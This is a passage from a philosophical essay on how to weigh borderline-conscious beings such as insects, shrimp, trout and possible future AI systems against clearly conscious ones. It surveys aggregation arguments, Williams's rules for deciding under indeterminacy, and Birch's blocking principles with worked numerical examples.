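A moral weight of one millionth looks harmless when we compare one insect with one person. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, show what happens when we count all the insects. They combine two claims, each of which many people would find reasonable:

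1. The moral concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for conscious states such as pleasure and pain.
2. Many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity for such states.

There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each counts for a millionth of a human, together they count for 10¹³ humans, more than a thousand times the number of people alive. Humanity would outweigh them only if an insect's weight were below roughly one billionth. Doubt about whether insects are conscious doesn't change the result much, because a credence of 10% only divides the total by ten. Weighting by brain size doesn't reverse it either, because, as Tomasik notes, insects have more neurons in total than humans do.

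If insects are borderline cases, the total is much less stable than it appears from these numbers. A billion ants that are alike in every relevant respect all count as conscious on the same sharpenings. Adding another billion like them doubles the value on those sharpenings and adds nothing on the rest, so it doesn't make it any clearer whether there is any value to count.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong make their argument in a review of three books that urge more concern for animals and artificial systems. They think all three books come close to a radical conclusion but stop short of it. Birch, for example, wants citizens' panels to decide which precautions are proportionate. The reviewers imagine a panel whose seats depend on each species' numbers, probability of being sentient and degree of sentience. If insects were given a 10% probability of being sentient, the panel would have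 about a hundred insect representatives for every human one.

Jeff Sebo's *The Moral Circle* (2025) is more explicitly radical. According to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, he treats four claims as having a real chance of being true: that insects and future AI systems matter morally for their own sake, that all beings that matter in this way have an equal stake in life, that value adds up across individuals, and that equal interests count equally whatever a being is made of and whenever it lives. If all four are true and a runaway trolley will kill either a human stranger or two ants, it seems we should save the ants.

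The reviewers point out that four claims can each be plausible while their combination is not. If each independently had a 10% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 1 in 10,000. Multiplying 10¹⁹ by that probability still leaves insects far ahead of humans, at least in human units. But some of the claims are moral, so the calculation averages across moral views, which Tomasik warns against. The argument from large numbers is therefore much stronger for someone who already accepts the moral claims and is unsure only about what insects feel.

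Sebo gives practical reasons to keep looking after humans. We have special bonds with some people, we often know better how to help them, and we can't help anyone for long if we neglect ourselves. He also favours policies that benefit both humans and animals, such as ending factory farming. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that the ants may be in your own garden and the human may be a stranger. They also ask why, on Sebo's principles, we should assume that our own needs come first.

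In the third book, *Animals, Robots, Gods*, the anthropologist Webb Keane describes how people in different cultures relate to animals, machines and gods, and suggests that people may come to treat AI systems as something like gods. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that worship, like love or companionship, could lead people to put AI systems' interests before human ones. Such attachments would be a reason to do so only if they can justify priorities, and the reviewers think we should still ask whether the systems really feel anything.

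### Resisting the conclusion or accepting it

The simplest way to resist is to give human interests extra weight. In *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, Clatterbuck compares two projects. One would benefit 100 million shrimp by 0.01 each if they are sentient, for a total of 1,000,000. With a 10% chance of sentience, its expected value is 100,000. The other would benefit 1,000 humans by 40 each, for a total of 40,000. The shrimp project has the higher expected value, but counting human welfare ten times as much raises the human project's value to 400,000. Any multiplier above 2.5 would reverse the ranking. Clatterbuck objects that nothing seems to determine the multiplier, so people can choose one that gives the answer they wanted. Anyone setting coefficients in St. Jules's model has the same problem.

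Replying that humans have greater capacities is better motivated, but it could backfire. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously convenient to say that humans are above the one threshold that matters and that no being could be above a further one. If our interests outweigh those of ants because we can deliberate, the interests of future AI systems with a greater capacity for conscious deliberation might outweigh ours.

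One can also deny that small benefits to many individuals can add up to outweigh a great loss to one. Clatterbuck's example is Martha Nussbaum's view that justice requires every individual to reach a certain level of various capacities, so benefits to some can't make up for losses to others. This blocks the argument whatever weight an insect has, but it also limits how far we may use numbers when everyone involved is human.

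Clatterbuck prefers to keep equal concern for equal suffering and question the rule of maximizing expected value. She distinguishes three kinds of aversion to risk, which don't all point the same way:

- Someone who especially wants to avoid the worst outcome will favour the shrimp even more, because the worst outcome is that vast numbers of them are suffering. On one formula, the agent squares the 0.9 probability of the better outcome, that shrimp aren't sentient. This lowers it to 0.81, so she acts as if there were a 0.19 chance that they are. The shrimp project is then worth 190,000, and the human project is still worth 40,000.
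- Someone who wants to be reasonably sure of making a difference will favour humans, since there is a 90% chance that helping the shrimp achieves nothing.
- Someone who dislikes acting on shaky probabilities will also favour humans, or will pay for more research on shrimp.

The second attitude gives many people the result they want without claiming that a shrimp's pain matters less than an equal human pain. In Clatterbuck's comparison of humans, shrimp and chickens, it favours chickens, which are both numerous and likely to be sentient. But it is designed for cases where we don't know whether an animal is sentient. If it is indeterminate whether helping a borderline animal achieves anything, the person helping doesn't have a 90% chance of achieving nothing. To apply Clatterbuck's attitudes to such animals, we would first have to treat indeterminacy as a kind of probability.

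Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that certain common principles, together with recent science and engineering, imply that humanity deserves far less priority than it gets. One is tempted to accept this conclusion, which means trusting an argument over the very strong conviction that humans come first, a conviction people have an obvious interest in holding. The other would rather replace or qualify the principles, but then has to say which one is false, and it isn't enough to say that it's whichever one puts insects ahead of humans.

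## Choosing an act when the value stays indeterminate

On the plain rule, treating the borderline pair is worth either 20 or 0, and it is indeterminate which. The agent objectively ought to treat the pair if they are conscious and the clearly conscious animal if they aren't, so it is also indeterminate what she objectively ought to do. She therefore needs an account of the decision ought, meaning what it is reasonable for her to do despite the indeterminacy.

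### Alpha and the Cabinet

*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) develops such an account from the case of Alpha, who is about to enter the Cabinet, an imaginary device invented by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. Someone called Omega will step out, and it will be indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega. This time the broker offers Alpha an investment. If she pays $100 now, Omega will receive thousands. If she refuses, she will spend the $100 on a party before she goes in. Alpha cares only about what happens to herself.

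Her life up to the Cabinet is worth −100, any further years +100, riches +100 and the party +10. Investing is therefore worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if she is Omega.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

Suppose instead that the machine had an even chance of letting Alpha through unharmed or destroying her and building someone else. The expected value of investing would be 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and that of refusing would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so she should invest. In the real Cabinet case the payoffs are the same, but she has no probabilities to assign to the table's columns.

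### Four patterns of response

Williams imagines making the offer many times, wiping Alpha's memory in between and changing the size of Omega's prize. She might show any of four patterns:

- She always accepts, whatever the prize.
- She always refuses, whatever the prize.
- She accepts when the prize is above a certain amount and refuses when it is below.
- She varies, sometimes accepting and sometimes refusing the very same offer.

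He argues for the fourth pattern by elimination, assuming that personal identity is what matters in survival. If Alpha always refuses, she gives Omega's welfare no weight in her self-interested choices, which would make sense only if Omega were someone else. If she always accepts, she treats Omega as definitely herself. The third pattern suits people who regard indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty or think that truth comes in degrees. Classical supervaluationists accept neither idea, so only the fourth pattern remains for them.

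Alpha could resist the first step by saying she refuses out of caution. Her worst result is −90 if she refuses and −100 if she invests. The philosopher Isaac Levi recommends roughly this policy for people with imprecise credences. Among the options that some credence in their range supports, they should pick the one with the best worst case. An agent who always passed over borderline animals could defend herself the same way, without claiming that the animals feel nothing. Williams offers the elimination only as a sketch, and he doubts that every kind of indeterminacy calls for the same response.

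### Acts that are not determinately wrong

In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams gives a rule for the decision ought that is more permissive than the fourth pattern. You may do anything that isn't determinately wrong. When the best act is the right one, you may choose any act that is best on at least one sharpening. Alpha may invest or refuse. The agent with the treatment may give it to the pair or to the clearly conscious animal, but she may not waste it, because on every sharpening she could do better. Adding the mouse's itch doesn't change what she may do, because treating the pair is then worth 20.01 or 0.01, which is still best on some sharpenings and not on others.

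The argument for the rule is that a neutral critic couldn't fault the agent for an act it permits. Suppose she treats the clearly conscious animal, and someone accuses her of wronging the pair. The accusation is correct only if the pair are conscious, so the accuser has taken a side on a question that nothing settles. Williams calls the resulting permission weak because it remains indeterminate whether she acted permissibly in the ordinary, strong sense.

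The rule forbids most compromises. Williams describes a patient who is borderline between life and death. Doctors can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a cheap and mediocre one, or none. If they were merely unsure whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment might be a sensible hedge. But if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, the expensive treatment is best on the sharpenings that count the patient as alive, and no treatment is best on the others. The cheap treatment is not best on any sharpening, so the rule forbids it.

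For the same reason, the agent may treat either the pair or the clearly conscious animal, but she may not toss a coin to decide which. Tossing a fair coin has an expected value of 15 if the pair are conscious and 5 if they aren't. Treating the pair would have a value of 20 in the first case, and treating the animal would have a value of 10 in the second.

This looks odd beside another proposal in Williams's 2014 paper, that she should choose at random, with chances that match the shares of the sharpenings. If 60% of the sharpenings include the pair, she should have a 60% chance of treating the pair. He distinguishes choosing at random from choosing to use a randomizing device. For example, someone offered two equally good cupcakes just takes one, without having a settled disposition to take that one or deciding to run a lottery. He grants that it is puzzling for a theory to favour making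 the choice oneself over using a coin that would give the same results with the same chances.

The argument from criticism doesn't support choosing at random, because an agent who treats the clearly conscious animal every time is as safe from neutral criticism as one who varies. If we doubt the argument by elimination, we can still accept that either choice is permissible without accepting that the agent should choose at random.

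The permission also has to work alongside ordinary uncertainty, which Williams suggests dealing with first, separately on each sharpening. Suppose the treatment has a 40% chance of working on the pair but is certain to work on the clearly conscious animal. On the sharpenings that include the pair, treating them has an expected value of 0.4 × 20 = 8, less than the 10 from treating the other animal. The agent should then treat the clearly conscious animal on every sharpening, so the indeterminacy doesn't affect the choice. To cover people with some credence in indeterminate theories of value, Horton and Ross propose the more general view that permissible options maximize expected utility relative to permissible preferences.

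### The spoon and the fork

Suppose you have promised to bring Williams's bower bird something blue, and you can bring a blue spoon or a blue-green fork. The spoon definitely keeps the promise, and it is indeterminate whether the fork does. You should surely bring the spoon, but the rule also permits bringing the fork, because doing so isn't determinately wrong.

Williams accepts that you may bring either but adds that a moral agent will bring the spoon. To bring the fork, you would have to judge arbitrarily that it is blue, and you could just as easily have judged that it wasn't. Even if you did the right thing, you would have done it by an unreliable method. He compares this to an unreliable coffee machine that happens to make a great cup, where the fault is in the machine and not the coffee. Good people avoid unreliable methods when they can, and you can avoid one here by bringing the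 spoon.

The same reasoning helps with a case that was a problem for the gap theorist. If the clearly conscious animal recovers by itself, the agent can only treat the pair or throw the treatment away. Treating the pair is worth 20 or 0, depending on how we sharpen "conscious", and throwing the treatment away is worth 0 on every sharpening. Treating the pair is therefore always at least as good, so it is determinately permissible, like the spoon, while throwing the treatment away is like the fork.

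Degree theorists need only one principle to explain why one should bring the spoon, and no separate point about reliable methods. Williams thinks they should choose whichever act it is most true to call permissible. If the fork is blue to degree 0.6, it is true to degree 0.6 that bringing the fork is permissible, but fully true that bringing the spoon is, so one should bring the spoon. Williams thinks no theory that revises standard logic can offer a better explanation.

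In the treatment example, this principle gives a definite answer where Williams's rule leaves a choice. If it is true to degree 0.6 that the pair are conscious, it is true to degree 0.6 that treating them is permissible and to degree 0.4 that treating the clearly conscious animal is, so she should treat the pair. If it is true only to degree 0.4 that the pair are conscious, she should treat the other animal.

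But the principle doesn't take into account how much is at stake. Suppose the clearly conscious animal would gain 19 from the treatment instead of 10. Treating the pair is then better by 1 if they are conscious and worse by 19 if they aren't. At degree 0.6, the principle still implies that we should treat the pair. A degree theorist who instead multiplies the pair's gain by that degree gets 12 for the pair and 19 for the other animal, and so would treat the other animal. That seems much better, which is a reason to use degrees to measure the value of outcomes and not just the permissibility of acts.

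### Throwing away the leftover

Expanding the choice slightly creates a problem for Williams's rule, even with his point about reliability. Suppose the clearly conscious animal needs a little less than the full dose, and the leftover could slightly ease the pair's injuries. That relief would be worth 2 in total if the pair are conscious.

| Option | Value if the pair are conscious | Value if they are not |
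|---|---|---|
| Give the pair the full dose | 20 | 0 |
| Treat the clearly conscious animal and give the pair the leftover | 12 | 10 |
| Treat the clearly conscious animal and throw the leftover away | 10 | 10 |

The rule permits throwing the leftover away, because doing so ties for best if the pair aren't conscious and so isn't determinately wrong. But throwing it away would be absurd, since giving it to the pair has no downside and might relieve pain on some sharpenings. Preferring determinately permissible acts doesn't help, because there are none here, as every option falls short of the best either if the pair are conscious or if they aren't.

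A neutral critic can say this without deciding whether the pair are conscious, because she only has to compare the last two rows. So the argument from criticism, which was supposed to support the rule, counts against it here.

In this case, throwing the leftover away is clearly unreasonable, which also undermines a more cautious response. Williams reports that Susanna Rinard's theory of decision for people with indeterminate beliefs, applied to such choices, would imply only that it is indeterminate how to act. On that view, it would be indeterminate whether throwing the leftover away is reasonable.

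There are two natural repairs. The first keeps Williams's ban on determinately wrong acts and adds a ban on dominated ones. An act is dominated if some alternative is at least as good on every sharpening and better on at least one. Giving the leftover to the pair dominates throwing it away, so the agent may choose only between the first two rows. This repair also explains why the agent shouldn't bring the fork, since bringing the spoon dominates it.

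The second repair adds up an act's values across the sharpenings, perhaps giving some more weight than others, and requires the act with the highest total. This allows compromises. Because it takes account of how large the differences in value are, it can also rule out bad compromises that we would permit if we allowed every act that isn't dominated. Suppose that dividing the dose would give the clearly conscious animal relief worth 5, and the pair relief worth 5.1 if they are conscious. Dividing the dose is then worth 10.1 on sharpenings that count the pair as conscious and 5 on the others, while treating only the clearly conscious animal is worth 10 on all of them. Dividing the dose isn't dominated, because it does better by 0.1 on some sharpenings, but it does worse by 5 on the others.

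With equal weight on the two columns, the three options in the table total 20, 22 and 20, so the agent should treat the clearly conscious animal and give the pair the leftover. Williams's rule permits this act only because it ties for best on the sharpening where the leftover does no good. If giving the pair the leftover reduced the clearly conscious animal's relief even slightly, the act would be best on no sharpening, and the rule would forbid it. I think this is the main reason to prefer the second repair. But the second repair needs numerical weights, which the agent has no obvious way to choose, and any exact weights again let a tiny bonus break a tie.

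In the original choice between the pair and the clearly conscious animal, suppose all sharpenings have equal weight and 60% of them include the pair.

| Rule | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Avoid determinately wrong acts, with or without the ban on dominated ones | Treat either |
| Choose at random in proportion to the sharpenings | Have a 60% chance of treating the pair |
| Choose the best worst case | Treat the clearly conscious animal (10 against 0) |
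| Choose the act it is most true to call permissible | Treat the pair (0.6 against 0.4) |
| Add up the weighted values | Treat the pair (12 against 10) |

If only 40% of the sharpenings include the pair, the last two rules switch to the clearly conscious animal. The rule of choosing the act with the best worst case gives the same result however small the share of sharpenings that exclude the pair, so it is hard to accept when nearly all of them include the pair.

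### Choosing more than once

If the agent may take either option each time she chooses, she can end up worse off for certain. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) uses this kind of problem to argue against representing confidence by a range of numbers. Elga describes two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses you $10 if it rains and wins you $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins you $15 if it rains and loses you $10 if it doesn't. You know you will be offered both, one right after the other.

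Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so it would be irrational to reject both. But suppose your credence in rain is a range from 10% to 80%. Bet A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60%, and bet B if it is above 40%. Your range includes numbers on both sides of each threshold, so it seems that you may turn down either bet, and if you judge them one at a time, you may turn down both. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people always have exact credences.

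Others think Elga rejected imprecise credences too soon. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, finds an acceptable rule that gives the right answer about the bets, but constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to avoid. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

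Indeterminacy produces the same problem. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers her half her money back to cancel the contract, enough for a mediocre party worth 5. Cancelling would leave her with 5 if she is Omega and −95 if she isn't, while keeping the contract would leave her with 100 or −100. Each choice is best on some sharpening, so the rule seems to let her cancel. But she would then be worse off in either case than if she had refused to invest, which would have left her with 10 or −90.

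Williams responds by having Alpha keep track of which sharpenings her earlier acts have ruled out. At first, all of them are available. Each act rules out the sharpenings on which it was wrong, and her next act must be best on at least one that remains. Investing was wrong on the sharpenings where she isn't Omega, so once she has invested, she may no longer cancel.

He offers two ways to understand the score. It could be just a record that keeps her acts consistent, while she remains as undecided as before about whether she is Omega. Or it could reflect her making up her mind, in which case investing involves coming to believe that she is Omega, though she knows the judgement is arbitrary. He finds the second reading more attractive.

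Unlike picking between equally good options, making up your mind commits you, and it also leaves some unease. Ruth Chang doubts that any unease remains. She imagines Jack, who has to put the borderline-bald Herbert into a "bald" or a "not bald" pile and has nothing left to worry about once he has done so. Williams replies that Jack is calm only because nothing depends on his choice. When someone's suffering depends on it, he thinks people do go on wondering whether they chose rightly. His point about unreliable methods explains why. The agent now believes she acted rightly, but she also knows she could easily have done what she now thinks is wrong.

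### Judging each moment separately

Sarah Moss rejects the demand for consistency. She defends the view that what is rational for you to do at a given moment depends only on your state of mind then, not on what you did earlier. If the agent still considers it an open question whether Alpha is Omega when the broker returns, she may cancel the contract. The two acts are bad in combination, but on this view neither was irrational when she did it.

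A similar case can arise with the animals. In the morning, the agent reserves the dose for the pair. By the afternoon the dose has weakened and would be worth only 8 to the clearly conscious animal, but still 20 or 0 to the pair. If she switches and gives it to the clearly conscious animal, she secures a certain value of 8, though she could have secured 10 that morning.

It does seem harsh to call the agent irrational just for changing her mind, as people often do about hard choices, especially when she had settled the matter arbitrarily. But even if Moss is right about what rationality requires, the agent has a moral reason to keep to her first decision or to avoid making it too early, because an animal suffers a loss that she could have foreseen and avoided.

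### Being paid to wait

In comments on an early version of Williams's paper, Elga raised a different problem that keeping score alone doesn't solve. The broker offers Alpha a few dollars, worth 1, to decide in five minutes instead of now. She would lose nothing by waiting, so she should take the money.

But she knows she chooses at random, so she has a 50% chance of investing later. If she is Omega, waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56, which is less than the 100 from investing now. If she isn't Omega, waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94, which is worse than the −90 from refusing now. Waiting isn't best on any sharpening, so the rule forbids it.

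Williams agrees that this is the wrong answer, and thinks two replies succeed. One is to judge Alpha's acts as parts of complete plans. "Wait, then invest" is worth 101 if she is Omega, and "wait, then refuse" is worth −89 if she isn't. Each is the best plan on some sharpening, and both begin with waiting. But a complete plan would have to cover every situation she might ever meet, and nobody makes plans like that.

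His other reply relies on making up one's mind. Alpha may assume she will act rationally in five minutes. On the sharpenings where she is Omega, acting rationally means investing, so she can be certain she will invest, and waiting is worth 101. On the others, she can be certain she will refuse. This gives the right answer, but it requires her to be certain, on each sharpening, about a choice she knows she will make at random. For a simple delay like this one, it would be easier to give up choosing at random. If Alpha can decide now what she will do in five minutes, she can take the money.

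### What one refusal commits the agent to

Suppose the borderline pair are both exactly like animal 450, and the agent treats the clearly conscious animal instead of them. Her choice is right only if the pair aren't conscious, so if she follows Williams, she must then rule out every sharpening on which they are conscious.

How much this rules out depends on the kind of indeterminacy. Suppose there are a hundred sharpenings of "conscious", which put the first conscious animal in the row at each number from 401 to 500. Fifty of them count animal 450 as conscious, and she crosses those out. The first conscious animal is now somewhere from 451 to 500. She may not later pass over a clearly conscious animal to treat two animals like number 430, because no remaining sharpening counts them as conscious. She may still do so to treat two like number 475, but the share of sharpenings that count them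 as conscious has fallen from 75 of the original 100 to 25 of the remaining 50. If she does treat them, the first conscious animal must be somewhere from 451 to 475.

The trout are different because the choice about them could settle how she treats most of the animal kingdom. If she treats one dog instead of two trout, she rules out the sharpenings on which "conscious" refers to a function and keeps those on which it refers to the neural mechanism behind that function in humans. She has then also decided against every other animal without that mechanism, perhaps including all birds, octopuses and crabs.

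Some refusals to treat a borderline animal rule out no sharpenings. If she can treat either one clearly conscious animal or one borderline animal, each with an injury worth 10, treating the clearly conscious animal is best or tied for best on every sharpening. She commits herself to rejecting some sharpenings only when she passes over borderline animals that, if conscious, would have benefited more than the animals she treats.

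Suppose a second dose arrives that only the pair can use. On the bookkeeping reading, she still regards it as indeterminate whether they feel pain, and giving them the dose is consistent with her first choice, so she should give it to them. But if she really made up her mind, she now believes that they feel nothing and has no reason to help. This is a good reason to prefer the bookkeeping reading, because an arbitrary judgement made under pressure shouldn't stop her from helping them once the pressure is gone.

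A consistency requirement is most plausible when it stops people from answering an indeterminate question one way and then the other to suit themselves. In one of Williams's examples, Alpha first accepts a holiday paid for with Omega's labour, which is fair only if she is Omega. She then has to decide who will pay for some further benefits of hers, and picks a third person, Beta, because Omega would have to work longer. That choice is right only if she isn't Omega. A laboratory would do something similar if it justified injuring borderline animals by saying that they feel nothing, and then cared for them with money meant for animals in pain.

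It is less plausible when the agent is only trying to be fair. Suppose she faces the original choice twice, with new animals of the same kinds, and treats the clearly conscious animal the first time and the pair the second. The total is 30 if borderline animals like these are conscious and 10 if they aren't. Treating the pair both times would have given 40 in the first case, and treating the clearly conscious animal both times would have given 20 in the second. Her sequence isn't best on any sharpening, so Williams must forbid it. But unlike Alpha when she cancels the contract, this agent hasn't accepted a certain loss, because no other sequence does better on every sharpening. The argument from certain losses therefore doesn't show that she must always decide the same way. To show that, Williams has to assume that a series of choices must, as a whole, be best on at least one sharpening,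 and anyone who thinks compromise can be reasonable in a single choice will reject this assumption too.

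## Weighing borderline beings against clear ones

Philosophers have proposed rules for lawmakers, who often have to decide how to treat animals without knowing whether those animals can suffer. The agent with the single treatment could borrow one of these rules, though her doubt about the borderline pair doesn't come from ignorance. Birch has also proposed four rules specifically for animals whose consciousness is indeterminate.

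### Rules made for uncertainty

Sebo (2018), in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, compares three ways of treating a being when we are unsure whether it is sentient:

- The incautionary principle permits us to treat it as non-sentient.
- The precautionary principle requires us to treat it as sentient.
- The expected value principle requires us to multiply the probability that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were.

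Suppose the agent simply didn't know whether the pair were conscious, and had a credence of 0.4 that they were. The incautionary principle would let her value treating them at 0. The precautionary principle would make it worth 20, and the expected value principle would make it worth 0.4 × 20 = 8. Since treating the clearly conscious animal is worth 10, only the precautionary principle would require her to treat the pair. Sebo finds the precautionary and expected value principles more plausible than the incautionary one. He concludes that if we accept either, we ought to treat many beings as having at least partial moral status.

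Birch (2017), in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle*, works out a version for lawmakers with one rule about evidence and another about action. Under the first, lawmakers have enough evidence that a whole order of animals is sentient once good experiments find one credible sign of sentience in one of its species. Under the second, they should aim to include every such order in animal protection law. For example, hermit crabs trade off shell quality against the strength of the electric shocks they get inside the shell. Birch thinks this is enough evidence to protect all decapods, an order of about 15,000 species that includes crabs and lobsters. Lawmakers should then look for the most cost-effective way to prevent the suffering, without first asking whether it is worth preventing.

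### Which reasons for caution survive

Birch sets a low bar for evidence because science and policy move slowly, and animals may suffer while lawmakers wait for proof. If an animal is a borderline case, proof will never come, so there is even less point in waiting. This gives an agent a reason to decide promptly, but the decision could still be to ignore the animal.

Birch's rule about evidence can still give a definite answer for a borderline animal, because an animal can clearly show a sign of sentience without being clearly sentient. If animal 450 learned to avoid places where it had been hurt, it would qualify for protection. But Birch trusts such signs partly because pain best explains them. If we make "sentient" precise in a way that excludes animal 450, something other than pain explains its behaviour.

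A second reason for caution is that, as Sebo (2022) argues in *Moral Circle Explosion*, treating someone as an object is worse than treating an object as someone. If it is indeterminate whether animal 450 is conscious, the agent doesn't determinately make either mistake, but one would still be worse than the other. Suppose giving the animal a painkiller uses up 1 unit of value and provides 10 if the animal is conscious. Giving it is better by 9 on the sharpenings that include the animal and worse by 1 on the rest. An agent who adds up the weighted values across sharpenings should give the painkiller if the ones that include the animal have more than a tenth of the total weight. Williams's rule permits her to withhold it, because the rule permits any act that isn't determinately wrong, regardless of how much better or worse the act is on each sharpening.

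Sebo also argues that past generations made serious moral mistakes, and that they more often excluded beings that mattered than included ones that didn't. This history is relevant because the agent may be wrong to think that animal 450's status is indeterminate. A better theory of consciousness might show that the animal was a clear case all along. If its status is indeterminate, the history seems irrelevant, since no overlooked fact could make her answer wrong. She therefore has reason to keep some ordinary caution, depending on how sure she is that the animal is borderline.

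The incautionary principle seems easier to defend when a being's moral status is indeterminate than when it is merely unknown. The main objection to the principle is that it lets us ignore real victims, but a neutral critic can't make that objection if nothing settles whether the borderline beings are victims.

Birch proposes a less demanding rule in his more recent book, *The Edge of Sentience*. As Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong quote it, it is reckless or negligent to create risks of suffering for a "sentience candidate" without considering which precautions are proportionate. An agent can easily follow this rule for animal 450, but to decide which precautions are proportionate, she must know how much weight to give a pain that is neither clearly present nor clearly absent.

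### The four blocking principles

Birch calls his rules for indeterminate animals "blocking principles" because they stop indeterminacy about an animal's status from leaving the agent with no answer about what to do. He is mainly concerned with radical indeterminacy, the kind that affects the trout, but the principles also apply to animals like number 450. They are:

1. The agent may treat the animal as conscious or as non-conscious, provided that her choices are consistent over time.
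2. She must treat it exactly as if it were conscious.
3. She must treat it as if it were conscious, but the interests of clearly conscious animals have absolute priority.
4. She must treat it as if it were conscious, but the interests of clearly conscious animals get extra weight. Birch calls the number by which she multiplies them a "determinacy multiplier".

The last three apply wherever the animal may suffer, so they don't tell the agent how to share out toys or treats. For the single treatment, the principles give these results:

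| Principle | Clearly conscious animal | Borderline pair | Whom to treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either way, consistently | 10 | 20 or 0 | Either |
| Exactly as conscious | 10 | 20 | The pair |
| Absolute priority | 10, counted first | 20, counted second | The clearly conscious animal |
| Extra weight of 1.5 | 15 | 20 | The pair |
| Extra weight of 3 | 30 | 20 | The clearly conscious animal |

The first principle adapts Williams's rule. Birch thinks it might be acceptable if borderline animals were rare, because an arbitrary first choice would then seldom affect later ones. Under radical indeterminacy, two vets with the same facts and values could choose differently, one favoring a dog over two trout and the other favoring the trout. Each would then have to make decisions for life that the other's first choice rules out. Williams expects such cases to make people queasy, but Birch considers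 "queasy" too weak a word when so much depends on an arbitrary first choice.

### Treating them exactly as conscious

The second principle applies the precautionary principle to indeterminate animals. It ignores the difference between clear and borderline cases, though it appeals to anyone who worries about leaving borderline animals in pain. Birch imagines having to choose between saving a clearly conscious being from torture and saving an indeterminately conscious one. It seems that we should save the clearly conscious being, but the principle gives no reason to prefer it.

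Suppose the agent must choose between treating the clearly conscious animal and treating just one of the borderline animals. Under the second principle, both options are worth 10, so she may choose either. But treating the borderline animal is dominated, because it is worth 10 on some sharpenings and 0 on the rest, while treating the clearly conscious animal is worth 10 on all of them.

The same issue could arise in laboratories. In 2008, a draft European directive on animal research included decapods. British research bodies objected that scientists sometimes use decapods instead of fish in safety tests, and that regulating both would remove an incentive to switch. The final directive of 2010 left decapods out. Birch replied in 2017 that a law can protect both groups and still encourage the switch, for instance by requiring less paperwork for decapods. If decapods were borderline cases and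 fish were clearly conscious, that would be a good reason to encourage the switch. Someone who accepted the second blocking principle couldn't give that reason, because she would have to treat the two groups' pains alike.

### Absolute priority

The third principle avoids this problem, but it gives extreme priority to clearly conscious beings. Suppose the agent could use the treatment either to spare a clearly conscious mouse a brief itch, worth 0.01, or to relieve a million borderline animals of serious injuries. The third principle requires her to treat the mouse.

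The third principle protects borderline animals when nobody else needs the resources. If a second dose arrives that only the pair can use, they get it. But money can nearly always help some clearly conscious animal instead. A charity that followed this principle would have to spend its whole budget on clearly conscious animals as long as any of them had an unmet need that involved suffering.

The principle also makes a great deal depend on where clear cases begin. The hundred sharpenings put the first conscious animal somewhere from 401 to 500, so animal 500 is clearly conscious and animal 499 is borderline. The slightest pain of animal 500 therefore takes priority over the worst pain of animal 499, though the two animals are almost identical. The line between clear and borderline cases is probably vague too, so the agent may be unable to tell which animals have absolute priority.

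### Choosing a multiplier

The fourth principle gives weight to the difference between clear and borderline cases without letting it override everything else. With a multiplier of *m*, treating the clearly conscious animal scores 10*m* and treating the borderline pair scores 20, so the scores are equal when *m* is 2. More generally, if each animal has an equally bad injury, one clearly conscious animal outweighs any number of borderline ones below *m*. Choosing *m* therefore means choosing how many borderline animals' injuries it takes to match one clearly conscious animal's.

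The multiplier also affects how much harm an agent may do to borderline animals. Suppose equal interests of clearly conscious beings count equally, and a scientist could give a clearly conscious human a benefit of 4 by causing animal 450 a harm of 10. The benefit outweighs the harm if the multiplier is 3, which makes it count as 12, but not if the multiplier is 2, which makes it count as 8.

The problems with the second and third principles narrow the choice of multiplier. A multiplier of 1 gives the second principle, which permits a dominated act when there is one animal of each kind. Any number above 1 avoids this. An unlimited multiplier would amount to absolute priority, so anyone who rejects the choice to relieve the mouse's itch needs a limit. But any finite number above 1 remains possible, and Birch recognises that finding a non-arbitrary multiplier is a problem for the fourth principle.

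One might calculate the multiplier from the share of sharpenings that count an animal as conscious. If the share is *s*, a multiplier of 1/*s* gives the same ranking as multiplying the borderline animal's benefit by *s*. Half of the hundred sharpenings count animal 450 as conscious, so its multiplier would be 2, and helping one clearly conscious animal would tie with helping two like number 450. The multiplier would be about 3.3 for animal 430, whose share is 30%, and about 1.3 for animal 475.

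This differs from Birch's principle, which has a single multiplier for all borderline animals. With a single multiplier of 2, relieving an injury in animal 401 would count half as much as relieving the same injury in animal 500, and as much as relieving it in animal 499. There would also be two sudden jumps, one at each end of the borderline stretch. A multiplier that shrinks along the row avoids both problems.

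Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, supports a sliding adjustment of this kind. His lecture discusses the principle that all and only sentient beings have interests worthy of moral consideration, and he expects sentience to have a "graded presence" in nature. Afterwards, the philosopher Selim Berker pointed out that worthiness comes in degrees, and Godfrey-Smith welcomed the suggestion that beings that are more clearly sentient have interests more worthy of consideration. This gives the agent a reason to rank animal 475 above animal 430, but it doesn't determine how much more animal 475 should count.

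Counting sharpenings gives a number only if we have already decided which ones to count and whether to weight them equally. This is especially hard for the trout. If we count one function and one neural mechanism as possible meanings of "conscious", trout qualify on one of two, and the multiplier is 2. But if we count having any global workspace and having one of the human design as separate functions, and trout have only the first, they qualify on one of three, and the multiplier is 3. The agent choosing between one dog and two trout would then treat the dog instead of facing a tie, though she has learned nothing about either animal.

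### The reflective bird

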